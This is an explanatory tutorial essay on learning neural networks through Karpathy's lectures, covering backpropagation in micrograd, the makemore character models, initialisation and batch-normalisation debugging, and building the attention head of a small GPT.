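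The fix creates a second bug. Because the slopes add up, those from the last training step are still there when the next backward pass begins, so the program has to set them all to zero first. Karpathy forgot to do this in the lecture while training a network to label four examples with 1 or −1. The network had three inputs, two layers of four neurons and a single output, with 41 parameters in all. He noticed the mistake only after the loss had fallen almost to zero, and he said it was the twentieth time in his life he had made it.

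A smaller problem with one parameter, $\theta$, shows why training can seem to work despite the mistake. The loss is $\theta^2$, $\theta$ starts at 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. The slope of the loss is $2\theta$, and the loss is lowest when $\theta$ is 0.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta$ with resets | 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| $\theta$ without resets | 1 | 0.80 | 0.44 | −0.01 | −0.45 | −0.81 |

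Without resets, each step includes all the earlier slopes, so the parameter speeds up. It reaches the bottom by the third step, when the correct program is only halfway there, and then overshoots. Karpathy's network still fit its four examples because they were so easy. He says the bug would probably have kept training from working well on a harder problem.

PyTorch also adds new slopes to the old ones until the programmer clears them, so people who never write an engine can also make the mistake of not clearing them. *M31*, Rudzicz's teaching module at Dalhousie University, lists this mistake among the common gradient bugs that students should learn to diagnose, alongside arrays of the wrong shape.

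### From single numbers to arrays

Micrograd lets learners ignore shapes, but real networks work on tensors, and their central operation is the matrix product. A layer takes a matrix $A$, with one row per example, multiplies it by a matrix of weights $B$, and adds a row of biases $c$:

$$D_{ij}=\sum_k A_{ik}B_{kj}+c_j$$

$G$ is the matrix of slopes of the loss with respect to $D$, which the backward pass already has when it reaches this layer. The task is to find the slopes for $A$, $B$ and $c$. In the fifth lecture, *Building makemore Part 4* (2022), Karpathy recommends writing out a case with two rows and two columns:

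$$D_{11}=A_{11}B_{11}+A_{12}B_{21}+c_1 \qquad D_{12}=A_{11}B_{12}+A_{12}B_{22}+c_2$$

$A_{11}$ appears in both of these and nowhere else. In the first, $B_{11}$ multiplies it, and in the second, $B_{12}$ does. By the multiplication rule and the adding-up rule from micrograd, its slope is $G_{11}B_{11}+G_{12}B_{12}$. The other entries follow the same pattern, which is itself a matrix product:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial A}=G\,B^{\top} \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial B}=A^{\top}G$$

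The symbol $\top$ means that a matrix's rows and columns are swapped. Each matrix product in the forward pass requires two in the backward pass, one to compute the gradient for the inputs and one for the weights.

Karpathy says he can never remember these formulas, so he works out which arrangement has the right shape. In his network, $A$ is 32 by 64, $B$ is 64 by 27, and $G$ is 32 by 27. The slopes for $A$ must form a 32 by 64 array, and the only way to get one by multiplying $G$ and $B$ is to transpose $B$ and put it second. This method fails when the weight matrix $B$ is square, as several are in a transformer, because $GB$ and $GB^\top$ then have the same shape and only one is right. A learner who relies on shapes also needs a gradient check.

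The biases bring in broadcasting, PyTorch's habit of repeating a smaller array to fit a larger one. Here there is one row of biases and 32 rows of examples, so PyTorch adds the same row to each of them. Every bias therefore affects the loss in 32 places. This is $b=a+a$ again on a larger scale, and the slopes have to add up:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_j}=\sum_i G_{ij}$$

With two examples whose slopes for the first output are 1 and 3, the first bias has a slope of 4, the sum of the two. Conversely, if the forward calculation sums a column into one number, the backward pass copies that number's slope to every entry in the column, because each entry affects the number equally.

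ARENA's version of the exercise includes this from the start. Learners write each backward rule as a separate function that receives the incoming slopes, the operation's output and its input. The function for the logarithm is a single line that divides the incoming slopes by the input. Another function undoes broadcasting by summing an array back to its original shape. Tests check each function as soon as the learner has written it. Learners then build the engine, which uses the same sorting and backward pass as micrograd and has to agree with PyTorch on small graphs. Those with time left rebuild PyTorch's basic building blocks and train a network to recognise handwritten digits.

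This is closer to real code, but someone who has never seen the chain rule in code would do better to start with micrograd. Another possible second step is the University of Illinois' *Machine Problem*, an assignment that builds the engine around NumPy arrays.

### The lecture without `backward()`

Karpathy's fifth lecture goes further than either exercise. He takes a network from the previous lecture, deletes the line that calls PyTorch's backward pass, and has the learner write the whole pass by hand. The network turns each of three letters into ten numbers, passes the resulting 30 through a layer of 64 neurons, and produces 27 scores for the next letter. It processes 32 examples at once.

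As Karpathy says, nobody writes out the backward pass by hand today except as an exercise. It was normal when he was a student, and he shows code from his 2014 paper on matching images with sentences in which he did so. Researchers then checked their gradients by nudging values slightly and measuring how the output changed. In this exercise, the learner has a better check, a function that compares each handwritten result with PyTorch's and prints the largest difference.

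In the first exercise, the learner works backward through the network one small operation at a time. The hard part is keeping track of branches. An array that feeds two later operations receives slopes from both, so the comparison reports an error until the learner has added both, even if every line so far is correct. Karpathy runs into this on camera before remembering that he has another branch to add. He also starts the biases at small random numbers instead of the usual zeros, because zeros can make a wrong formula give the right answer.

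The second exercise replaces the dozen or so steps at the end with one formula. The network's raw scores, or logits, become probabilities through the softmax function, $p_i=e^{l_i}/\sum_j e^{l_j}$, and the loss is $-\ln p_y$, where $y$ is the correct letter. Combining these with logarithms gives

$$L=-l_y+\ln\sum_j e^{l_j} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial l_i}=p_i-\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } i=y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

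This is cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. If the model gives three letters probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second letter is correct, the slopes of the loss with respect to the three scores are 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1. Gradient descent therefore lowers the first score, raises the second by slightly more, and lowers the third a little. The slopes always sum to zero. Karpathy compares them to forces in a system of pulleys, where a confident mistake produces a strong pull and a perfect prediction produces none. For a batch of 32 examples, the learner also divides the slopes by 32, because the loss is an average over the batch.

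The third exercise does the same for batch normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers inside a network at a reasonable size. For each neuron, it subtracts the mean over the 32 examples and divides by the standard deviation. It then multiplies by a learned number $\gamma$ and adds another. This is much harder than cross-entropy because the mean and the standard deviation depend on the whole batch, so changing one example changes the output for all 32. If $x_i$ is the input for example $i$, $\hat x_i$ is its normalised value, $g_i$ is the slope for its output, $s$ is the standard deviation and $n$ is 32, the result is

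$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}=\frac{\gamma}{s}\left(g_i-\frac1n\sum_j g_j-\frac{\hat x_i}{n-1}\sum_j g_j\hat x_j\right)$$

The first term is what the slope would be if the mean and standard deviation were fixed. The second accounts for the change in the mean, and the third for the change in the standard deviation. A simple test is to check that the 32 slopes sum to zero, which they do. They must because adding the same amount to all 32 inputs raises the mean by that amount and leaves the output unchanged.

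In the final exercise, the learner trains the network with these handwritten rules in place of PyTorch's. Karpathy tells people to try each step before he shows the answer, and warns in the video's description that the lecture is "not super intended to be simply watched". The batch normalisation formula is of little use later, since current language models normalise in other ways, but the practice with shapes, branches and checks remains useful. Someone short of time can get nearly all of that practice from the first two exercises.

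### Whether anyone needs to understand it

Karpathy argued for this work in a December 2016 essay, "Yes you should understand backprop", and repeats the argument at the start of the fifth lecture. He calls backpropagation a leaky abstraction, meaning that people can use it without knowing how it works, but sometimes they need to know. He gives examples in which the code runs without reporting an error, but the network trains badly or not at all.

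One problem is saturation, in which a layer hardly learns because the slopes of its activation functions are too small. The sigmoid, a relative of tanh that squashes numbers into the range from 0 to 1, is almost flat at both ends. Its slope is $z(1-z)$, where $z$ is the output. This slope is at most 0.25 and falls to about 0.01 when the output is 0.99. The backward pass multiplies these slopes together, so ten layers of sigmoids shrink the gradient by a factor of at least a million, unless large weights make up for it. Tanh is also almost flat at both ends. If the bias of Karpathy's example neuron goes up from 6.88 to 8, the output rises to 0.96 and the local slope falls from 0.5 to 0.07.

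Other functions don't remove the problem entirely. A commenter on *why gradients vanish and explode*, a post on the forum LessWrong, blamed vanishing slopes on repeated sigmoids. The post's author replied that they used to think so too but no longer see a fundamental link. Any long chain of multiplications can shrink or explode. Multiplying a hundred factors of 0.9 gives about 0.00003, and multiplying a hundred factors of 1.1 gives nearly 14,000. Karpathy's example is the recurrent network, an older design that applies the same weights at every step of a text.

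A ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, can fail more completely because its slope is exactly zero for negative inputs. If a neuron's weights change so that its input to the ReLU is negative for every example, the gradient for those weights is zero and gradient descent alone will not change them. Researchers call this a dead neuron. Google's machine learning course suggests lowering the learning rate to help prevent it.

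Karpathy's last case comes from code he found online. Its author capped the loss to stop rare, very wrong predictions from causing huge updates. If a prediction is 5 too high and the loss is the squared error, the loss is 25 and its slope is 10. Capping the slope at 1 gives a smaller step in the right direction. Capping the loss at 1 makes it constant around this point, so the slope is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prediction.

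Another LessWrong post, *neural networks as non leaky mathematical abstraction*, takes the opposite view. Its author thinks network designers can treat automatic differentiation (autograd) as "magic" that works out how much each weight contributed to the error. A programmer with basic algebra can learn to use Keras, a library for building networks, in a few days. New optimisers and loss functions appear constantly, but the author can't remember the last paper that proposed a major improvement to autograd, which suggests that hardly anyone needs to look inside it. The author also says users can change a network's shape or its activation function (such as tanh or ReLU) without learning the underlying details.

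One commenter disagreed. They had spent a lot of time trying to make new loss functions work with various networks, often with little success, and often needed to know what was going on "under the hood".

The post is mostly right about standard designs. Someone who trains a well-tested network with its recommended settings will rarely meet a saturated sigmoid, because its designers have already dealt with the problem. But the post's advice to swap activation functions freely is risky, since this can cause flat slopes or dead neurons. New losses and unusual changes to a network are also fairly common in research, including safety research.

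However, the argument supports less study than Karpathy asks for. In each of these cases the engine returns the correct slopes, since the capped loss is flat and the dead neuron's slope is zero. To see the problem, a researcher has to know that training follows slopes, that a flat function has zero slope, and that long products shrink or grow. A learner can get the first two from micrograd in an afternoon or two, and the third by thinking about its multiplication rule. Deriving batch normalisation on paper gives the learner more practice but doesn't make these failures easier to foresee.

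### What the toy leaves out

Someone who has written micrograd can add an operation to PyTorch by writing its forward calculation and a rule for passing gradients back. Karpathy shows an example from PyTorch's documentation that does this for a polynomial. The learner can check the backward rule by changing an input slightly, measuring how much the output changes, and comparing the resulting slope with the one the rule gives.

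But they will have little idea what makes PyTorch fast. Micrograd creates a Python object for every addition and multiplication. For the network with 41 parameters and its four examples, it creates about 300 objects before the loss. In the fifth lecture, the last layer alone needs 55,296 multiplications for a batch of 32, and micrograd would create an object for each. PyTorch records the whole product as one operation and hands it to code that runs many of the multiplications in parallel, on a GPU if there is one. *Micrograd++*, a small teaching library, also records a whole product as one operation, using NumPy arrays, and can train larger networks as a result. Karpathy's microgpt still works on single numbers.

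An engine has to keep the results of the forward calculation until the backward pass has used them, because the multiplication rule uses the original inputs. Storing 300 numbers in micrograd takes almost no memory, but in a large language model the stored activations can take up more space than the parameters. Engineers often discard some of them and recalculate them later.

Near the end of the first lecture, Karpathy looks for PyTorch's backward rule for tanh. A search for the word returns about 2,800 results in 406 files, and after 15 minutes he hasn't found the rule. A discussion between developers then leads him to two versions, one for CPUs and one for GPUs. The CPU version is long because it has separate branches for complex numbers and for a 16-bit number format. Both versions contain a line that multiplies the incoming slope by one minus the square of the output, as the learner's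 rule does.

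## Training small character models and finding what is wrong with them

After the first lecture, Karpathy's students train models that invent names, mostly letting PyTorch compute the gradients. A model can train badly even when its gradients are correct, and the makemore lectures teach students to notice this, mainly by working out what a number should be before looking at it. Most of the losses below come from *makemore_Bigrams* and *makemore_BatchNorm*, a learner's annotated reruns of two of the lecture notebooks.

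### Letter pairs, counted and then learned

The second lecture, *The spelled-out intro to language modeling*, begins with a model that needs no gradients. The learner counts how often each pair of adjacent characters occurs across all 32,033 names, with a dot marking the start and end of a name. The counts for the 228,146 pairs go into a 27-by-27 table, and dividing each row by its total turns them into probabilities. The letter "m" occurs 6,642 times and is followed by "a" 2,590 times, so the model gives "a" a 39% probability after "m".

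The average loss of this table is 2.454. The names it generates are poor ("mor", "kondlaisah", "anchshizarie") because it chooses each letter using only the one before it. It also gives "andrejq" an infinite loss, because no name in the file contains "jq" and that pair therefore has zero probability. Adding 1 to every count before dividing fixes this and hardly changes the loss on the whole file.

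The learner then builds the same model as a neural network. Its 729 weights, one for each cell of the table, start as random numbers. The previous letter selects a row of 27 scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In *makemore_Bigrams*, gradient descent lowers the loss from 3.77 to 2.56 in 25 steps, and a run of 100 steps ends at roughly the same loss as the model built by counting.

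The two methods agree because of the cross-entropy slope from Karpathy's backpropagation exercises, which is $p-1$ for the correct letter and $p$ for every other. Adding up these slopes over all the pairs gives the slope for the weight $W_{ij}$, the score for letter $j$ after letter $i$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}=\frac{n_i\,p_{ij}-N_{ij}}{n}$$

Here $N_{ij}$ is the count for the pair, $n_i$ is the total for the row, and $n$ is 228,146. The slope is zero when $p_{ij}=N_{ij}/n_i$, which is the probability from counting. This loss has no other low point where training could get stuck. For pairs that never occur, the network can only approach a probability of zero, because reaching it would take a score of minus infinity.

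The formula also explains why the notebook uses a learning rate of 50, which would be far too high for most networks. If the model currently gives "a" a probability of 10% after "m", the slope is $(664-2590)/228{,}146\approx-0.0084$. A rate of 50 raises the score for "a" after "m" by 0.42, whereas a rate of 0.1 would raise it by less than 0.001.

*MicroGPT Visualized* opens with the same count table, which a reader can understand there without programming. The network version takes more work to get the same answer, but it can be extended to longer contexts.

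### Three letters of context

A table for two previous letters needs 729 rows, and one for three needs 19,683. Most of those rows would contain few counts or none. In the third lecture, *Building makemore Part 2*, Karpathy replaces the table with a network based on a 2003 paper by Bengio and colleagues about predicting words. The paper's network gives each word a short vector of learned numbers called an embedding, and Karpathy's does the same for each letter. In his example, the phrase "a dog was running in a" does not appear in a model's training data. The model can still make a reasonable prediction of the next word if the data included "the dog was running in a" and the model has learned similar vectors for "a" and "the".

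The version in *makemore_BatchNorm* has the same layout as the network in Karpathy's backpropagation exercises, with ten numbers per letter, but it has 200 tanh neurons instead of 64. It has 11,897 parameters, while the equivalent table has more than half a million cells.

A network this size could start to memorise its examples, so the learner shuffles the names and splits them into three sets. The learner fits the parameters on the training set, which has 80% of the names, and uses the dev set, which has 10%, to choose between designs and settings, such as the number of neurons. The last 10% is the test set, which the learner should use very rarely, because every choice based on a score makes that score slightly overstate how well the network does on new names.

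To find a learning rate, Karpathy raises it slightly at every step, from 0.001 to 1, and plots the loss against it. Low rates barely reduce the loss, and very high ones make it jump around. In *Epoch 7*, one learner's notes on this exercise, the best rates were between 0.1 and 0.2. The learner chose 0.1 and later cut it to 0.01. The method is rough because the network is already partly trained when it reaches the higher rates.

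After 200,000 steps, the loss is 2.124 on the training set and 2.165 on the dev set. The gap is small, so the model has done little memorising. During training, the notebook prints the loss for single batches of 32 examples. These losses range from 1.83 to 2.48 in the second half of the run, so learners who judge a change by one of them will mostly be seeing noise.

The model now generates names such as "amorie" and "quintis", and its loss is well below the table's 2.454. The network has two faults, although most beginners would be satisfied with it at this point.

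### A starting loss of 27.9

An untrained model should give each of the 27 symbols about the same probability, so its loss should start near $\ln 27\approx3.30$, as microgpt's does. This network's loss starts at 27.88, which means the typical probability it gives the correct symbol is less than one in a trillion, far worse than guessing.

Karpathy traces the fault backwards from the loss. He prints the 27 scores for one example and finds them extreme. Each score is a sum of 200 neuron outputs, mostly close to 1 or −1, multiplied by random weights with a standard deviation of 1. Its standard deviation is therefore up to $\sqrt{200}\approx14$. The largest of 27 scores is typically about two standard deviations above the average, so it exceeds the correct letter's score by around 28. Softmax then gives nearly all the probability to one arbitrary letter, and the loss is roughly equal to the gap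 between the two scores.

The fix is to multiply the output weights by 0.01 and set the output biases to zero. The starting loss becomes 3.32, and the final dev loss falls from 2.165 to 2.131. Karpathy avoids setting weights to exactly zero, although he thinks it would probably be fine in this layer. In a hidden layer, neurons that start out identical can receive identical slopes and stay identical.

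The loss curve also changes shape. The original curve drops sharply at the start and then flattens because the first training steps shrink the network's oversized scores. A beginner could easily mistake this drop for fast learning.

### Saturated neurons and the scale of the weights

The remaining fault is saturation, which doesn't show in the starting loss. A histogram of the 200 neurons' outputs has tall spikes at −1 and 1, where very little gradient gets through to the earlier weights. Karpathy draws a grid with a row for each example and a column for each neuron, and colours a cell white if the output is beyond ±0.99. Much of the grid is white. An all-white column would mean that a neuron learns almost nothing from any example in the batch. There are no such columns, which is why the network trained at all.

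The cause is again the scale of the weights. If a neuron adds up $n$ inputs with a standard deviation of 1, each multiplied by an independent random weight with standard deviation $\sigma$, the sum has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{n}$$

With 30 inputs and $\sigma=1$, the sum has a standard deviation of about 5.5, while tanh is past 0.99 at an input of 2.65. Setting $\sigma=1/\sqrt n$ keeps the sum at the scale of its inputs. People usually multiply this $\sigma$ by a factor called the gain, to compensate for the activation function shrinking the values. The gain is $\sqrt2$ for a ReLU, which sets half of the values to zero, and PyTorch suggests 5/3 for tanh. Karpathy looked for the origin of 5/3 and couldn't find it. Researchers call this method Kaiming initialisation, after Kaiming He.

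Karpathy first picks a factor of 0.2 by looking at histograms, and the dev loss falls to 2.10. The formula gives $\tfrac{5}{3}/\sqrt{30}\approx0.30$, which also results in a loss of 2.10. But the formula still works when a network has too many layers to adjust by eye.

This table puts the losses on one scale. The second row follows from the letter totals in the count table. The first three rows give losses on the whole file, and the others give losses on the dev set.

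| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 3.30 |
| Overall letter frequencies, ignoring the context | 2.82 |
| One previous letter | 2.45 |
| Three previous letters, badly scaled | 2.17 |
| Output weights fixed | 2.13 |
| Hidden weights fixed as well | 2.10 |

Together, the two faults raise the loss by about 0.07, much less than using more letters lowers it. Karpathy says a network with one hidden layer trains well despite such mistakes, but that with 50 layers they can prevent training altogether. He suspects the three-letter context now limits the model, and the sixth lecture gives it more letters. Telling a bug from a design limit is part of the skill, because debugging can't fix a design limit.

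### Plots for a deeper network

For the rest of the fourth lecture, Karpathy uses a network with six layers and about 46,000 parameters. He trains it for either one step or a thousand and plots what is happening inside it.

He first plots a histogram of the activations in each tanh layer. With a gain of 5/3, about 20% of the first layer's values are beyond ±0.97, and later layers settle at around 5%. With a gain of 1, the values shrink towards zero from layer to layer, while a gain of 3 saturates far too many neurons. He then plots histograms of the gradients, which should have about the same spread in every layer because otherwise some layers will learn much faster than others.

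The plot he considers most useful compares the size of each update with the size of the weights it changes:

$$r=\frac{\operatorname{std}(\eta\,\partial L/\partial W)}{\operatorname{std}(W)}$$

Karpathy wants $r$ to be about 0.001, or −3 on a logarithmic scale. If the weights have a standard deviation of 0.3, the gradients 0.003 and the learning rate is 0.1, then the updates are about 0.0003 and $r$ is 0.0003/0.3, or 0.001. When he sets the learning rate far too low, the ratio falls to about 0.0001. When he leaves out the $1/\sqrt n$ factor, it rises to 0.03 or even 0.1 in some layers and is lower in others. The target is only a rule of thumb. Even in a healthy network, the output layer exceeds it at first because its weights start out deliberately small.

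*LDL 6*, a LessWrong post by a learner, describes a network that sometimes "completely fails to learn". The learner guessed that too many negative starting weights had left the ReLUs stuck, but couldn't tell whether this was right. A histogram might have helped, and counting the neurons that output zero for every example would have tested the guess in a few lines of code.

### What batch normalisation fixes and complicates

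Batch normalisation makes the weights' starting scale matter much less. Karpathy can change the gain to 0.2, or leave out the $1/\sqrt n$ factor, and the activations still look healthy. But the updates do change, and without the factor he has to multiply the learning rate by ten to bring $r$ back to about 0.001. The learner derives the backward pass of batch normalisation in the following lecture.

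The method doesn't improve the one-layer name model, where the dev loss stays at 2.10. Each prediction depends on the whole batch, which adds some random variation and happens to discourage memorising. A single name has no batch, so the usual solution is to keep running averages of the mean and spread during training and use those afterwards. The layer therefore behaves differently in training and in use, and the programmer has to switch between the two modes. By default, PyTorch moves the running averages 10% of the way towards each new batch's values. Karpathy thinks this is risky with only 32 examples in a batch, so he uses 0.1%.

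He says this layer has repeatedly caused him problems, and advises students to avoid it where they can. GPT-style models instead use layer normalisation or a close variant, which computes its averages within each token's vector and so keeps examples separate. Better optimisers and residual connections have also made the exact starting scale less important.

Batch normalisation is still worth teaching for a few decent reasons. It was the first method that made very deep networks reliably trainable, and ResNets, which ARENA's participants build, use it throughout. It also introduces learners to a layer that behaves differently in training and evaluation. They will see this again with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. Someone going straight to transformers could skip the running averages but should still work through the plots.

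### Silent failure and the "Recipe"

Karpathy had made this point more generally three years before the lecture, in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019). Ordinary software often stops with an error message when a programmer makes a mistake, but a neural network usually keeps running: "Most of the time it will train but silently work a bit worse." In one of his examples, an off-by-one error gives a language model the token it is supposed to predict as part of its input, so its loss is misleadingly low.

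His remedy is to start with something very simple, predict what each change will do, and investigate whenever the prediction fails. He spends hours looking through the data before writing any network code. Then he sets up training and evaluation with a tiny model, fixes the random seed so that runs repeat exactly, and makes several checks:

- The starting loss should match the value worked out in advance, as with $\ln 27$.
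- A model trained with all its inputs set to zero should do worse than one with the real inputs.
- The model should be able to memorise a single small batch, reaching the lowest loss possible on it.
- The data should look right immediately before it enters the network, after all the preprocessing.

Karpathy makes the model larger only after that, adding one thing at a time and checking that each addition helps as much as he expected. The makemore lectures follow this order. If he had changed the output weights, the hidden weights and the normalisation all at once, he would have got a better result without knowing which change had produced it.

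The *Recipe* is based on one expert's experience rather than experiments. Isola (2024) built on it in an MIT lecture, *Hacker's guide to DL*, and described the lecture as personal opinions and anecdotes. Some of the *Recipe*'s advice is out of date. It tells readers not to get too excited about unsupervised pretraining, although it acknowledges that the method was doing well for language, where it has since become standard. The checks have lasted better because they don't depend on the type of model.

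### A bug that passes the first tests

The *Recipe* describes a common bug in which code mixes up the examples in a batch. This could happen in the name model if a learner stores the letter vectors with the letter's position first, as an array of 3 positions by 32 examples by 10 numbers. The next layer needs 32 rows of 30 numbers. PyTorch's `view` produces that shape without an error, but it only splits the same sequence of numbers in new places. Row 1 receives the first letters of examples 1, 2 and 3, and row 2 receives those of examples 4, 5 and 6. The network then makes nearly all its predictions from other examples' letters.

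The starting loss is still about 3.3, as it should be, so the learner moves on to memorising one batch. The first five names in the file (emma, olivia, ava, isabella and sophia) give exactly 32 examples. All five names begin from the same empty context, which the data follows with five different letters. The best a correct model can do there is give each letter a probability of 1/5, so its lowest possible loss on the batch is

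$$\frac{5\ln5}{32}\approx0.25$$

The broken model can go lower, to about 0.04, because the mix-up happens to give those five examples different inputs. A learner who has calculated 0.25 will know from this that something is wrong, but one who expects zero will be pleased with the result.

If the learner misses it and trains on all the names, the loss falls to about 2.8 and stays there. That is the loss from predicting letters using only their overall frequencies, which suggests the network is getting nothing useful from its input. Training with the inputs set to zero gives about the same loss, which confirms this.

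To find the cause, the learner can use a test from the *Recipe*. They replace the loss with the sum of the outputs for one example, say the sixth, run the backward pass, and look at the slopes on the letter vectors. Only the sixth example's vectors should have nonzero slopes. Here, nonzero slopes appear on examples 16, 17 and 18 instead, which suggests the mistake is in the line that rearranges the array. Swapping the first two dimensions before flattening fixes it.

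Milder versions are harder to notice. If each row contains the right letters plus some from other examples, the network can learn to ignore the extra ones, and the only symptom may be a slightly higher loss.

### Which habits need a broken model

A video can teach well enough that the starting loss for $k$ equally likely symbols is $\ln k$, that initial weights should be scaled down by the square root of the number of inputs, and that the test set should be saved for the end. It can also show what a histogram of saturated activations looks like. Someone who only watches the fourth lecture will probably remember to check the starting loss, because the check takes one line of code and has a definite right answer.

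Deciding where to look is harder to learn this way. Karpathy already knows what is wrong with his network and goes straight to the relevant plot, whereas a learner who gets a disappointing loss has to consider a dozen possible causes and doesn't know whether there is a bug at all. In the third lecture he makes some mistakes on purpose to show students how to fix them, but the ones he points out, such as multiplying integers by decimals, produce error messages, so they are poor practice for finding silent bugs.

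Learners can practice debugging by deliberately breaking a working notebook. They can remove the $1/\sqrt n$ factor, cut the learning rate a hundredfold or flatten an array in the wrong order, and, before running the code, write down which plot should change. Having a friend or an AI model add one bug without saying where is even better, since learners already know where their own bugs are. An hour or two of this after the fourth lecture is probably more useful than watching the lecture again, particularly for a future research engineer.

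## Building a small GPT

The makemore networks read a fixed number of letters and have separate weights for each position in that window. A transformer calculates, for each new text, how much every earlier character should count. In *Let's build GPT*, Karpathy (2023) writes one from an empty notebook in just under two hours. He adds one component at a time and retrains the model after almost every addition. The finished program has about 200 lines.

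The training text is about one million characters of Shakespeare, with 65 different symbols, counting capitals, punctuation and line breaks. Karpathy trains on the first 90% and uses the rest for validation, as he used the dev set for the names. The program draws random chunks from the text. A chunk of nine characters contains eight examples, because the model can predict the second character from the first, the third from the first two, and so on. It makes all eight predictions in one pass. Training therefore covers every context length from one to eight, so the finished model can start writing from a single character.

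The build starts with the letter-pair model again, now a 65-by-65 table of scores. Its first loss is 4.87, about 0.7 higher than the $\ln 65\approx4.17$ it would get by giving all 65 characters equal probability. PyTorch fills the table with random scores that have a standard deviation of 1, which adds about 0.5 to the loss on average. The remaining 0.2 is probably chance, because the first batch has only 32 predictions. After more than 10,000 training steps, the loss is about 2.5.

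Karpathy then splits the table into two parts, a vector of 32 numbers for each character and an output layer that turns a vector into 65 scores. The split doesn't reduce the number of parameters with 65 characters, but it does with a large vocabulary. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 34b*, Thomas (2026) starts building GPT-2 with the same two parts, using 50,257 tokens and vectors of 768 numbers. A full table of token pairs would need about 2.5 billion parameters. The two parts need 77 million, but they can only approximate the full table.

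### Averaging over earlier characters

The first version of attention has nothing to learn. At each position, the program averages the vectors of that character and all earlier ones. Karpathy writes this with loops, which are slow, and then gets the same result from one matrix product:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac12&0\\ \tfrac13&\tfrac13&\tfrac13\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&7\\6&4\\6&5\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}2&7\\4&5.5\\4.7&5.3\end{pmatrix}$$

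The second matrix holds a vector of two numbers for each of three characters. Each row of the first matrix holds the weights for one position, so the middle row averages the vectors of the first two characters. The zeros above the diagonal keep later characters out of the average, because the model's task is to predict them.

Karpathy next produces the same weights less directly. He starts with a score of 0 everywhere, replaces the scores above the diagonal with minus infinity (this step is the causal mask), and applies softmax to each row. Since $e^0=1$ and $e^{-\infty}=0$, he gets the first matrix back. (In *Let's build GPT* he says here that tokens from the past cannot communicate, but he means tokens from the future.) This version is more useful because the scores no longer have to be equal, so the model can learn to give some characters more weight than others.

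An average also loses the order of the characters. The strings "emm" and "mem" have the same average because they contain the same letters. Karpathy therefore adds to each character's vector a second learned vector that depends only on the character's position in the chunk. GPT-2 has a learned vector for each of 1,024 positions. The original 2017 transformer used fixed sine waves instead. According to *Notes on Implementing GPT 2 from scratch*, Karpathy noticed that GPT-2's learned vectors still look partly like waves.

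### Queries, keys and values

An attention head calculates the scores from the text. It multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. Karpathy describes the query as "what am I looking for" and the key as "what do I contain". The value is the information the position passes on if its key matches. To score an earlier position, the head takes the dot product of the current query with that position's key: it multiplies them entry by entry and adds the results.

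If $q_i$ is the query at position $i$, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value at position $j$, and $d$ is the head size (the length of these vectors), the weights and the output are

$$w_{ij}=\frac{e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_{m\le i}e^{\,q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d}}\quad\text{for } j\le i \qquad\qquad o_i=\sum_{j\le i}w_{ij}\,v_j$$

The table shows the calculation for one row for a head of size 4. The current position is the third of four, and the model has to predict the fourth character.

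| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query times key | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Divided by $\sqrt4$ | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| After the mask | 2 | 0 | 1 | $-\infty$ |
| Exponential | 7.39 | 1 | 2.72 | 0 |
| Weight | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0 |

The exponentials add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. If the first entries of the value vectors at the first three positions are 1, 0 and 1, the first entry of the output is $0.67+0.24=0.91$. Without the mask, the fourth position would get 64% of the weight, and the model could read the answer from its own input.

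Dividing by $\sqrt d$ keeps the scores at a reasonable size. A dot product sums $d$ terms, so its standard deviation grows with $\sqrt d$, like the sums in the makemore networks. With Karpathy's head size of 16 and entries with a standard deviation of 1, the undivided scores would have a standard deviation of 4. Large scores make softmax put nearly all the weight on one position. In the example above, leaving out the division changes the weights to 0.87, 0.02 and 0.12. A head that starts training with extreme weights also learns slowly, because softmax is almost flat there, like a saturated tanh.

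The head takes about 15 lines of PyTorch. In the comments, B is the number of chunks in the batch and T is the number of characters in each.

```python
import torch
from torch import nn

class Head(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, width, head_size, context):
        super().__init__()
        self.query = nn.Linear(width, head_size, bias=False)
        self.key = nn.Linear(width, head_size, bias=False)
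        self.value = nn.Linear(width, head_size, bias=False)
        allowed = torch.tril(torch.ones(context, context))
        self.register_buffer("allowed", allowed)   # fixed, not learned

    def forward(self, x):                          # B x T x width
        T = x.shape[1]
        q, k, v = self.query(x), self.key(x), self.value(x)
        scores = q @ k.transpose(-2, -1) / k.shape[-1] ** 0.5  # B x T x T
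        scores = scores.masked_fill(self.allowed[:T, :T] == 0, float("-inf"))
        return scores.softmax(dim=-1) @ v          # B x T x head_size
```

Learners who compare their GPT with the diagram in "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) will find parts that they have not built. The paper describes a translation model with an encoder, which reads the whole source sentence without a causal mask, and a decoder, which writes the translation. The decoder has extra attention layers that take their keys and values from the encoder. A GPT has no source sentence to read, so it consists of a decoder without those extra layers.

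### The rest of the block

Karpathy replaces the single head of size 32 with four heads of size 8 and joins their outputs into a vector of 32 numbers. The query, key and value matrices still have the same total number of parameters, but each head has its own attention weights over the earlier characters. One head could give a high weight to recent vowels and another to the start of the line.

The feed-forward network comes next. In its final form, it expands the 32 numbers at each position to 128, applies a ReLU, and reduces them back to 32. Attention and the feed-forward network together form a block, and a transformer repeats the block several times.

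When Karpathy stacks several blocks, the results are disappointing, because the network has become deep enough to be hard to train. He fixes this with residual connections, like those in a ResNet, and later with layer normalisation:

$$x\leftarrow x+\text{attention}(\text{norm}(x)) \qquad x\leftarrow x+\text{feedforward}(\text{norm}(x))$$

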